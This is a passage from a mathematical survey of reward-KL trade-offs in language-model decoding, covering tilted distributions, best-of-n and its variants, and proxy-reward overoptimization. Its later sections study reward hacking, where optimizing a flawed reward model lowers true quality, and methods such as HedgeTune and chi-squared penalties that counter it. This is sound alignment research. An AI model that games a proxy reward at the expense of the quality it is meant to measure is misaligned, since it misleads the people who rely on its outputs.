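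In the earlier example with three responses, the variance of the reward at $w = 1$ is 0.576. Raising the weight to 1.1 adds 0.058 to the mean reward and 0.061 to the divergence. The ratio of the reward increase to the divergence increase is 0.95, which lies between the slope of 1 at $w = 1$ and the slope of 0.91 at $w = 1.1$.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, note that sweeping the weight traces the best possible trade-off. This follows from the shortfall identity, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses to define a policy's regret. Since the shortfall is never negative, every policy $\pi$ satisfies, for every positive $w$,

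$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + L(w)}{w}$$

The right-hand side is a line in the divergence, with slope $1/w$, that touches the curve at the point for $w$. A policy above the curve would also be above one of these lines, which the inequality rules out.

Published curves usually average the reward and the divergence over many prompts. If every prompt has the same $w$, the averaged curve also has slope $1/w$, because $w$ is a common factor in all the terms.

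### Normal rewards and the square-root law

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $L(w) = w\mu + w^2\sigma^2/2$, and the formulas give

$$\text{gain} = w\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{w^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where the gain is the increase in mean reward over the base model. The tilted rewards are still normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, but their mean is higher by $w\sigma^2$. A gain of one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats, two take 2 nats, three take 4.5 and four take 8. Doubling the gain requires twice the weight and four times the divergence.

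The divergence depends on the product $w\sigma$. A weight of 10 gives 0.5 nats if $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50 nats if $\sigma = 1$. In the second case the formula gives a gain of ten standard deviations, but a draw from a normal distribution has a probability below $10^{-23}$ of landing that far above the mean. Few real reward distributions are likely to stay normal that far out.

If $L$ is finite around zero, the reward gain grows approximately as the square root of the divergence near $w = 0$. The gain is approximately $w$ times the variance of the reward under the base model, and the divergence is approximately $w^2/2$ times the same variance.

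Researchers noticed the square-root relationship between reward and divergence in experiments before they had explained it. Mroueh reports that Bai and colleagues (2022) observed it in reinforcement learning, and that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found it for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. These fits were for the reward being optimized, which can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure declines.

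### Pass-or-fail rewards

The curve has a different shape when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table gives the exact values for a base model that succeeds 5% of the time.

| $w$ | Success rate | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 28.0% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 51.4% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 74.2% | 1.66 |
| 5 | 88.7% | 2.31 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2.99 |

The success rate rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the weight grows. It rises fastest at $w = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$, where successes and failures are equally common and the variance is greatest. Plotted against the divergence, the success rate has a slope that decreases from the start. Going from $w = 0$ to 1 adds 7.5 percentage points at 1.8 units of reward per nat. Going from 2 to 3 adds 23 points at 0.4 units per nat, and going from 5 to 10 adds 11 points at 0.17 units per nat.

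The divergence can't exceed $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats, the ceiling given earlier for pass-or-fail rewards.

### Saturation for bounded rewards

The same ceiling exists whenever the reward has a maximum that the base model sometimes reaches. If the responses with the highest reward have total base probability $p^*$, the divergence approaches $\ln(1/p^*)$ as $w$ grows, and the curve ends there. When a single long response has the highest reward, the ceiling may be too high to matter in practice. For example, if that response has a base probability of $e^{-100}$, the ceiling is 100 nats.

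The mean of a bounded reward can also level off while the divergence keeps growing without limit. Suppose a response's reward is the fraction of the base model's responses that it beats, so that the mean reward is the win rate against the base model. If ties are negligible, this reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. At large weights, the mean reward is about $1 - 1/w$ and the divergence is about $\ln w - 1$. A weight of 10 gives a win rate of 90% and a divergence of 1.3 nats, and a weight of 100 gives 99% and 3.6 nats. Each further nat of divergence reduces the remaining gap to 100% by a factor of $e$.

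### How the tails of the reward set the ceiling

Most reward distributions are neither exactly normal nor two-valued. Mroueh shows that the square root is still a ceiling for any reward with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that for some constant $\sigma$ and every $w$,

$$L(w) \le w\mu + \frac{w^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Every policy then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

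*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof for normal rewards that also works for sub-Gaussian rewards. Substituting the sub-Gaussian condition into the straight-line bound shows that the gain is at most $\mathrm{KL}/w + w\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $w$. This bound is smallest at $w = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal and sum to $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

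The constant $\sigma$ is generally larger than the standard deviation. In the pass-or-fail example, the standard deviation is 0.22. Using it as $\sigma$ would limit the gain to 0.29 at 0.87 nats, but the actual gain is 0.46. The smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the condition for this reward is 0.39, which limits the gain to 0.52. For any reward between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ satisfies the condition, so the gain is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

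Mroueh points out that no alignment algorithm can exceed this limit. A larger gain requires a base model whose rewards have heavier tails. If the steered model's rewards are also sub-Gaussian, with constant $\sigma_\pi$, a second limit applies: the gain is at most $\sigma_\pi\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)}$, with the arguments of the divergence reversed. This second limit can be lower than the first when the steered model's rewards vary much less than the base model's.

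Sub-gamma tails are heavier. They satisfy the condition with the last term divided by $1 - cw$, for weights below $1/c$, and the ceiling becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} + c\,\mathrm{KL}$. An exponentially distributed reward with mean 1 is an example, with $\sigma = c = 1$. Its exact values are

$$\text{gain} = \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{w}{1-w} + \log(1-w), \qquad w < 1$$

At $w = 0.9$, the reward gain is 9 at a divergence of 6.7 nats. A normally distributed reward with the same standard deviation would gain 3.7 at the same divergence. The slope $1/w$ is always above 1, so each additional nat of divergence adds more than one unit of reward.

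### Rewards with no tilted optimum

For the exponential reward, the average of $e^{wr}$ is infinite when $w \ge 1$, because $e^{wr}$ grows at least as fast as the probability of a high reward shrinks. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states the formula for the tilted optimum only for cases where this average is finite.

Capping the reward at some value $B$ and tilting the base model by the capped reward gives a policy with a finite normalizer $Z_B$. This policy's value on the original KL-penalized objective is at least $\beta \log Z_B$. If the uncapped average is infinite, $Z_B$ and the objective both grow without limit as the cap rises, so no policy is optimal. For the exponential reward at $w = 1$, $Z_B = B + 1$, so a cap of 1,000 gives an objective of at least 6.9.

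In the earlier example of responses with no length limit, the average becomes infinite at a weight of about 0.53, so the curve's slope never falls below $1/0.53 \approx 1.9$ units of reward per nat.

With still heavier tails, the base model's average of exp(weight × reward) is infinite at every positive weight, so there is no curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. Such a policy almost always responds as the base model would, but very rarely produces a response with an enormous reward. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$. The base model's reward then exceeds a million once in $10^{12}$ responses. Raising that frequency to once in 10,000 increases the mean reward by about 200 and adds less than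 0.002 nats of divergence.

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and their average is always finite. The tail can still look heavy over the range that matters. To check whether it does, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The evidence for a heavy tail was ambiguous on 30,000 sequences of random tokens.

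A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about events rarer than about 1 in 16,000, which corresponds to roughly 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. They found no way to gain a large reward with little divergence, but a better search might.

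### Best-of-n on the same axes

Best-of-n has no guidance weight, but it also trades divergence for reward. Let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's responses with a reward no higher than a given response's. If no two responses tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence from the base model is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

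*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which papers had for years used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The calculation treats $u$ as continuous, but a language model's responses are discrete, and the model can draw the same one more than once. If the base model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$ and keeps growing with $n$.

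The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. If no response has a base probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, or 0.0005 nats for $n = 16$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The formula is inaccurate for prompts with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found a large error at $n \approx 20$ with Gemma 9B. They propose estimating the divergence from the base model's probability of the selected response. Curves plotted with the formula put best-of-n too far to the right, so they understate how well it does.

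The formula is exact for normal rewards, which allows a direct comparison with the tilted distribution at equal divergence. The table lists gains in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the base model's reward. Dividing the tilted gain in these units by $\sigma$ gives the weight at which the tilted distribution has the same divergence.

| $n$ | KL from base (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Tilted gain | KL from best-of-n to tilted (nats) |
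|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.67 |

Best-of-16 therefore corresponds to a guidance weight of about $1.9/\sigma$ and achieves 92% of the largest possible gain. The last column comes from the shortfall identity. When two policies diverge equally from the base model, their rewards differ by $1/w$ times the divergence between them.

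The number of draws best-of-n needs grows exponentially with the divergence. When $\sigma = 1$, a weight of 10 gives a divergence of 50 nats, and best-of-n would need about $e^{51}$ draws, or more than $10^{22}$, to match it.

The threshold method draws responses until one exceeds a fixed reward. Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a single draw passes. With normal rewards and a divergence of 1.84 nats, it gains 1.52 standard deviations, less than best-of-16. But it takes only 6.3 draws on average, and best-of-6 would gain 1.27. The threshold method therefore gains more than best-of-n for a similar number of draws, but less for the same divergence.

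### When best-of-n matches the tilted distribution

Yang and colleagues use a result about long responses to explain why best-of-n performs well. They assume that the base model draws each of $m$ tokens independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of one term per token. They set $n = e^{m\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted divergence per token. As $m$ grows, the divergence from best-of-n to the tilted distribution, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

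At 0.02 nats per token, $n$ would be about 400 for 300 tokens and about 500 million for 1,000 tokens. The theorem also concerns divergence per token, so the total may keep growing. With normal rewards, the total rises from 0.29 nats at $n = 16$ to 0.67 nats at $n = 1{,}000$, although it falls as a share of the divergence from the base model, from 16% to 11%.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to the fixed-memory models and step-by-step rewards described earlier. The number of draws must still grow exponentially with length. Modern language models and reward models satisfy neither set of assumptions.

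For bounded rewards, Mroueh gives a bound that holds at finite length. One factor in the bound shrinks as the permitted divergence grows, but another grows faster than the first shrinks, because a larger divergence requires a larger weight. With rewards between −1 and 1, the bound exceeds 1,000 nats at $w = 5$, which is too large to be useful.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two distributions are identical at finite $n$. Best-of-n multiplies base probabilities by $n u^{n-1}$, and the tilt multiplies them by $e^{wr}/Z_w$. The two factors agree for every response only if

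$$r = b + \frac{n-1}{w} \log u$$

where $b$ is the maximum reward. In other words, the amount by which a response falls short of the maximum must have an exponential distribution. With a discrete set of responses the match can't be perfect, but for equally likely responses with rewards of this form the remaining divergence shrinks with the square of their number.

For such a reward, the equivalent weight is $(n-1)/\sigma$. Best-of-16 then corresponds to a weight of $15/\sigma$ and gains 0.94 standard deviations. For normal rewards, it corresponds to a weight of $1.9/\sigma$ and gains 1.77 standard deviations. The divergence is 1.84 nats in both cases, so no general conversion from $n$ to $w$ exists, even after adjusting for the scale of the reward.

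The condition may explain a numerical result that Yang and colleagues call striking. They generated models and rewards at random, and with more than 1,000 possible responses, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution at every $n$ up to 1,000. Their reward was the log of a random probability. If they generated those probabilities by normalizing uniform random numbers, the rewards would almost exactly follow the distribution that the condition requires.

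### Soft best-of-n

In most cases best-of-n is below the curve at finite $n$. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, replace the choice of the highest reward with a random one. The method draws $n$ responses and selects response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{w r_i}$. At $w = 0$ this returns an ordinary base-model response, and at very large $w$ it becomes best-of-n. For a fixed weight, the output approaches the tilted distribution as $n$ grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

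$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{soft}}) \le \frac{1}{n} \sinh^2\left(\frac{w}{2}\right)$$

The proof assumes a finite set of responses but nothing about how the model generates them. Reducing the bound to 0.1 nats takes 3 draws at $w = 1$ and about 55,000 at $w = 10$. The bound applies to the divergence with the tilted distribution as its first argument. The shortfall in the KL-penalized objective uses the opposite order, so the bound doesn't directly limit it. Verdun and colleagues prove separately that the relative loss in expected reward also shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

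They also show why best-of-n, which selects among whole responses, becomes inefficient as responses get longer. Suppose tokens are independent and the reward is the average of token rewards between 0 and 1. This average varies little among long responses, so high values are rare. Raising it by 0.1 can require about 400 draws for 300 tokens and 500 million for 1,000 tokens. Sampling several candidates for each token and selecting among them avoids this growth in the number of draws, but the reward model then has to score candidates at every step.

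### What the curve bounds for approximate decoders

The curve is an upper bound on expected reward for every decoder, whatever prefix score it uses. A decoder with an average divergence of 2 nats can't exceed the curve's value at 2 nats. A measured point clearly above the curve therefore indicates a mistake, such as different prompts, a different temperature for the base model or a poor estimate of the divergence.

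There is no corresponding lower limit on reward at a given divergence. A decoder that only reduces the temperature, for instance, diverges from the base model without using the reward at all. To find how far a decoder's reward falls below the curve, compare its distribution over whole responses with the tilted distribution that diverges equally from the base model. The shortfall is $1/w$ times the divergence from the decoder to that tilted distribution, where $w$ is the weight at that point on the curve and not the decoder's own setting.

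The weight of an approximate decoder does not determine its reward and divergence, or the slope of the path they trace as the weight grows. In the two-branch tree at $w = 5$, the decoder retrained on its own completions has a higher reward than the exact one, but it also has a higher divergence and does worse on the objective for $\beta = 0.2$. Raising the weight can even lower the reward, as in the expected-reward measurements of Zhou and colleagues.

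A developer can estimate the comparison curve without building an exact decoder. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per prompt from the base model, weighted each one by $e^{wr}$ and normalized the weights. The same responses can be reused for every $w$, with the weighted average of the rewards estimating the mean reward and the weights' departure from uniform estimating the divergence.

The estimated divergence can't exceed $\ln 8{,}192 \approx 9.0$ nats, its value when one response has all the weight. The estimate becomes unreliable well before that, because a few responses then determine both averages. With normal rewards, the highest of 8,192 draws is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the true curve reaches 4.2 at 9 nats and keeps rising.

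## What happens to the true reward when the reward is a proxy

The reward $r$ that a decoder optimizes comes from a reward model and is a proxy for the true reward $r^*$, which is harder to measure, such as careful human judgment or the correctness of a proof. Raising the guidance weight $w$ never lowers the mean proxy reward under the tilted distribution, but it can lower the mean true reward.

### The covariance rule

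When $w$ rises slightly, the log-probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the current mean. Multiplying each response's change in probability by its true reward and summing gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\big[r^*\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(r^*, r)$$

The covariance between the proxy and the true reward is never negative when the proxy is perfect, because it is then the variance of the reward. With an imperfect proxy, its sign can change as the weight changes, because the covariance is taken over the tilted distribution. The proxy may track the true reward well among typical base-model responses but badly among the responses that a large weight makes more likely. The mean true reward peaks where the covariance passes from positive to negative. Beyond that point, a larger weight lowers the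 mean true reward, even if divergence is not penalized.

Now suppose that divergence does have a cost, and the developer wants to maximize $\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ but can tilt only by the proxy. The divergence grows at a rate of $w$ times the variance of the proxy, so at the best weight

$$w = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(r^*, r)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r)}$$

The second fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts the true reward from the proxy, and it is 1 for a perfect proxy. If a point of proxy reward brings only half a point of true reward, the best weight is half of $1/\beta$.

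### A proxy that is wrong about one response in a thousand

Suppose the base model produces responses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.049 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −5. The two rewards are equal except on D, which has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward.

| $w$ | Probability of D | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Covariance | KL from base (nats) |
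|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 1.14 | 0.35 | −1.23 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.392 | 2.63 | −1.29 | −5.31 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 4.31 | −3.78 | −3.48 | 5.31 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.86 under the base model, so this proxy would score well on an ordinary validation test. But the true reward peaks just above $w = 0.67$ and is almost back to its starting value at $w = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a weight of $w = 1/\beta = 2$ gives a mean true reward of −3.78, whereas the best weight for the true objective is about 0.54.

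### Independent errors

If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward under the base model, the mean true reward never falls as the guidance weight $w$ increases. Suppose $r = r^* + e$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $e$ is the error. Then $\exp(wr)$ is the product of $\exp(wr^*)$ and $\exp(we)$, and because of the independence, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward. The mean true reward is therefore the same as if the decoder had used $r^*$ at the same weight.

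The error still adds divergence without raising the true reward. If the true reward and the error are both normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, guidance raises the true reward by $w\sigma^2$, as it would with a perfect proxy, but the divergence is twice as large. At equal divergence, the gain is 71% of what a perfect proxy would give.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward and the proxy's error both have light tails and the true reward has no upper bound, the mean true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. They acknowledge that the proof needs the two to be independent, which real reward models seem to violate, and that plausible weaker conditions are not enough. In their counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error has variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the proxy is unbiased at every level of true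 reward. Among responses with ever higher proxy rewards, the mean true reward approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because a higher true reward within that range makes a high proxy reward more likely. With either limit, the mean true reward stays bounded while the proxy reward grows without limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If the proxy has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an enormous mean proxy reward with almost no divergence, as an earlier example showed. If the true reward has a light tail, its mean can't move far without divergence. As divergence approaches zero, the mean proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the mean true reward returns to the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. This part of the theory doesn't assume independence.

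A second theorem covers a policy that accepts only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. It assumes that the error is independent of the true reward and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the true reward's. As the threshold rises, the mean true reward of the accepted responses falls back to the base model's, because a very high proxy reward almost always comes from a large error.

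These policies are possible optima, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow during training, which could still improve the true reward. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. They also tested existing reward models and found mostly light tails.

### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the downturn in 2023. In this kind of experiment, a fixed reward model serves as the true reward, and researchers train proxies on its preferences. According to Mroueh, the proxy reward kept rising with divergence under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, while the true reward eventually deteriorated. Best-of-n did better when the proxy was closer to the true reward. Since independent light-tailed errors can't produce a downturn, Kwa and colleagues infer that the proxies' errors depended on the true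 reward. The features that received undeservedly high scores probably also made the responses worse.

Later experiments showed the same pattern. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise. As $n$ grew, the true reward rose and then fell with some proxies but fell from the start with others, for which the best weight was therefore zero.

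Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found a downturn in accuracy on GSM8K when best-of-n used a general-purpose reward model. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so the downturn isn't just caused by using one reward model to judge another.

### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to locate the peak directly. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the setting at which the true reward stops rising. For a tilted distribution, this is the weight at which the covariance is zero. The true scores can come from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every request.

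A controlled test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the highest-scoring responses. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best weight achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from $n \approx 50$ onward.

They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When rewards are percentile scores, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same mean proxy reward. A developer can therefore use it to approximate the tilted distribution by tuning only the Poisson mean.

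The curve can have more than one turning point even when the true reward is bounded, contrary to what Khalaf and colleagues claim. If we add a fifth response to the four-response example, with base probability one in a billion and both rewards equal to 10, the mean true reward still peaks near 0.51, then falls to about −3.7, and then rises towards 10 as $w$ grows. The curve has at most one peak if the average true reward at each proxy score first rises and then falls as the score increases. Otherwise, a search that assumes one turning point may stop at the wrong one.

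### Bounds from the proxy to the true reward

Mroueh gives an upper bound on the true reward of a policy tilted by the proxy. It is equivalent to the earlier straight-line bound on the reward-KL curve for the same $w$, with the true reward in place of the proxy. At $w = 1$ in the four-response example, the upper bound on the gain over the base model is 0.71, while the actual gain is 0.01.

To explain the measured downturn, Mroueh also assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows with divergence. The bound then becomes the square-root ceiling minus a penalty proportional to the divergence of the true reward's tilted distribution.

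If the proxy is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward on every response, the gains in the two rewards differ by at most $2\epsilon$ under any policy. For best-of-16, Mroueh's version of this bound limits the difference to $1.56\epsilon$. A proxy that is accurate everywhere is therefore safe to optimize at any guidance weight, but developers can't check every response. In the four-response example, $\epsilon$ is 10 solely because of the proxy's error on response D.

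### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues instead assume that the proxy is accurate on average. They measure its root-mean-square error $\epsilon$ over the base model's responses and describe a policy by its coverage coefficient, the policy's average of its own probability ratio to the base model:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

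By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy overestimates the policy's mean true reward by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. In the example at $w = 1$, $\epsilon$ is 0.32 and $C$ is 7.6, so the bound is 0.87. The actual overestimate is 0.79.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the base model and still have a large coverage coefficient. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy assigns 1 to a response that deserves 0 and has a base probability of one in 100 million. If the proxy is otherwise perfect, $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time diverges from the base model by only 0.13 nats, but the proxy overestimates the policy's average reward by 0.01, or 100 times $\epsilon$. The policy's coverage coefficient is about 10,000, which does reflect the risk of such an overestimate.

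Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are problems where it falls short of a comparison policy by at least $\frac{1}{4}\epsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is at least 16 and is an upper bound on the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. Best-of-n can do worse. A larger $n$ makes a good response more likely to be among the candidates but also increases an error term that grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. Even with the best $n$, the worst-case loss is of order $\epsilon^{2/3}$, which is 0.01 for $\epsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants.

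They reach the lower limit, up to a constant, by penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is half of $C(\pi) - 1$ in their definition. The optimal policy then has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left(0, \frac{r(x,y) - c(x)}{\beta_\chi}\right)$$

where $\beta_\chi$ is the penalty's coefficient and the constant $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so extreme scores have less influence. The algorithm samples this policy by rejection. Once $n$ is large enough for a given $\beta_\chi$, drawing more responses can't push the true reward below the guaranteed level. The best coefficient still depends on $\epsilon$ and $C$, which developers usually don't know. Huang and colleagues also note that the KL-tilted distribution can miss this guarantee at every value of $\beta$.

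### Adjusting the base model's temperature

Wang and colleagues, in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, keep the exponential tilt but also raise the base probabilities to a power $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\alpha,w}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{w\,r(x,y)}$$

This is equivalent to changing the base model's temperature over whole responses. An $\alpha$ above 1 makes rare responses rarer, including those the proxy overrates. In the four-response example, setting $w = 1.2\alpha$ and raising both makes the decoder favor B. The mean true reward reaches 0.97 at $\alpha = 20$ and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows, compared with a peak of 0.51 with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. No finite setting is therefore best, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can happen in general.

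They choose the weights by gradient ascent on a small set of questions with known answers. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter vision model answered science questions with help from an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when taking its most probable answer. With 200 calibration questions, the combination generally did better than either the model or the proxy. When the proxy was less than 40% accurate, roughly the level of guessing, the best weight on it was negative, because the proxy's choice of an answer was evidence against that answer.

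The second experiment combined four language models on GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 answers, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The table shows accuracy on 1,119 held-out questions, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the answers | Alone | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Calibrated weights, sampling | Calibrated weights, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
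| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from selecting among many answers, which best-of-n also does. Calibration adds 1 to 3 points for the three weaker models when the method takes the top score, and nothing for Phi-3.5. The experiment also changes which models do the scoring, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the temperature.

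### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right penalty depends on how many responses score near the maximum. They scale the proxy to between 0 and 1 and assume that the fraction of responses within $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 5$, about 40% of responses are within 0.01 of the maximum; with $\kappa = 0.2$, one in 10 billion is. They call the $\kappa = 5$ case heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues use that term differently.

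When many responses score near the top, their analysis favors the chi-squared penalty, because the exponential tilt adds distortion for little gain. When high scores are rare, it favors the KL penalty, which concentrates more strongly on them. Best-of-Tails estimates $\kappa$ from the highest scores in each prompt's sample and sets an order $q = 1 + \kappa/(\kappa + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate across prompts. It then selects a response with probability proportional to

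$$\left[1 + (q-1)\,\frac{r}{\beta}\right]^{1/(q-1)}$$

As $q$ approaches 1 this becomes $e^{r/\beta}$, the ordinary tilt with $w = 1/\beta$. At $q = 2$ it is linear in the reward.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and parts of the MMLU exam with three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Best-of-n often lost accuracy at large $n$ while its proxy reward kept rising. The chi-squared method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the decline at large $n$ and reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared method.

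The comparison may understate what a chi-squared penalty can do. For $q$ above 1, the exact optimum also shifts the reward by a constant that depends on the prompt, which Hsu and colleagues' formula omits. In the four-response example, the formula at $q = 2$ gives a mean true reward of at most 1.19, while the exact chi-squared optimum reaches 1.47.

### Whether a KL penalty protects the true reward

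The case for the KL penalty depends on the tail of the error. If the error $r - r^*$ is sub-Gaussian under the base model with constant $\sigma_e$, the square-root ceiling applies to it as well as to the reward. The proxy's overestimate can then grow by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ under any policy, so limiting the KL to 0.5 nats limits the growth to $\sigma_e$. This protection is real, but $\sigma_e$ depends on rare errors that seldom appear in ordinary samples.

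The argument against relying on the KL penalty is that it responds to divergence from the reference model, not to error in the proxy reward. A larger $\beta$ only stops the decoder earlier along the tilted path, which reduces both the harm from bad scores and the benefit from good ones. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

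The amount of divergence doesn't determine the true reward either. In the four-response example, the tilt at $w = 1.5$ and best-of-40 both diverge by 2.42 nats, but the tilt has a mean true reward of −1.29 and best-of-40 has 1.60. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so D's inflated score of 5 gives D no extra advantage over C. The table gives each method's best result on the example.

| Method | Best setting | Mean true reward | KL from base (nats) |
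|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt by the proxy | $w \approx 0.67$ | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Tilt with adjusted temperature ($\alpha > 0$) | $w = 1.2\alpha$, $\alpha \to \infty$ | approaches 1.00 | approaches 1.39 |
| Chi-squared penalty | $\beta_\chi = 0.053$ | 1.47 | 3.04 |
| Best-of-n | $n = 40$ | 1.60 | 2.42 |
| Tilt by the proxy's percentile | $w \approx 29$ | 1.67 | 2.68 |
| Tilt by the proxy, capped at 2 | $w \to \infty$ | approaches 1.86 | approaches 3.00 |

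The ranking is specific to a proxy whose only error is an extreme score, and finding these settings requires knowing the true rewards. But the ranking suggests that changing how the decoder treats extreme scores can matter more than changing $\beta$.

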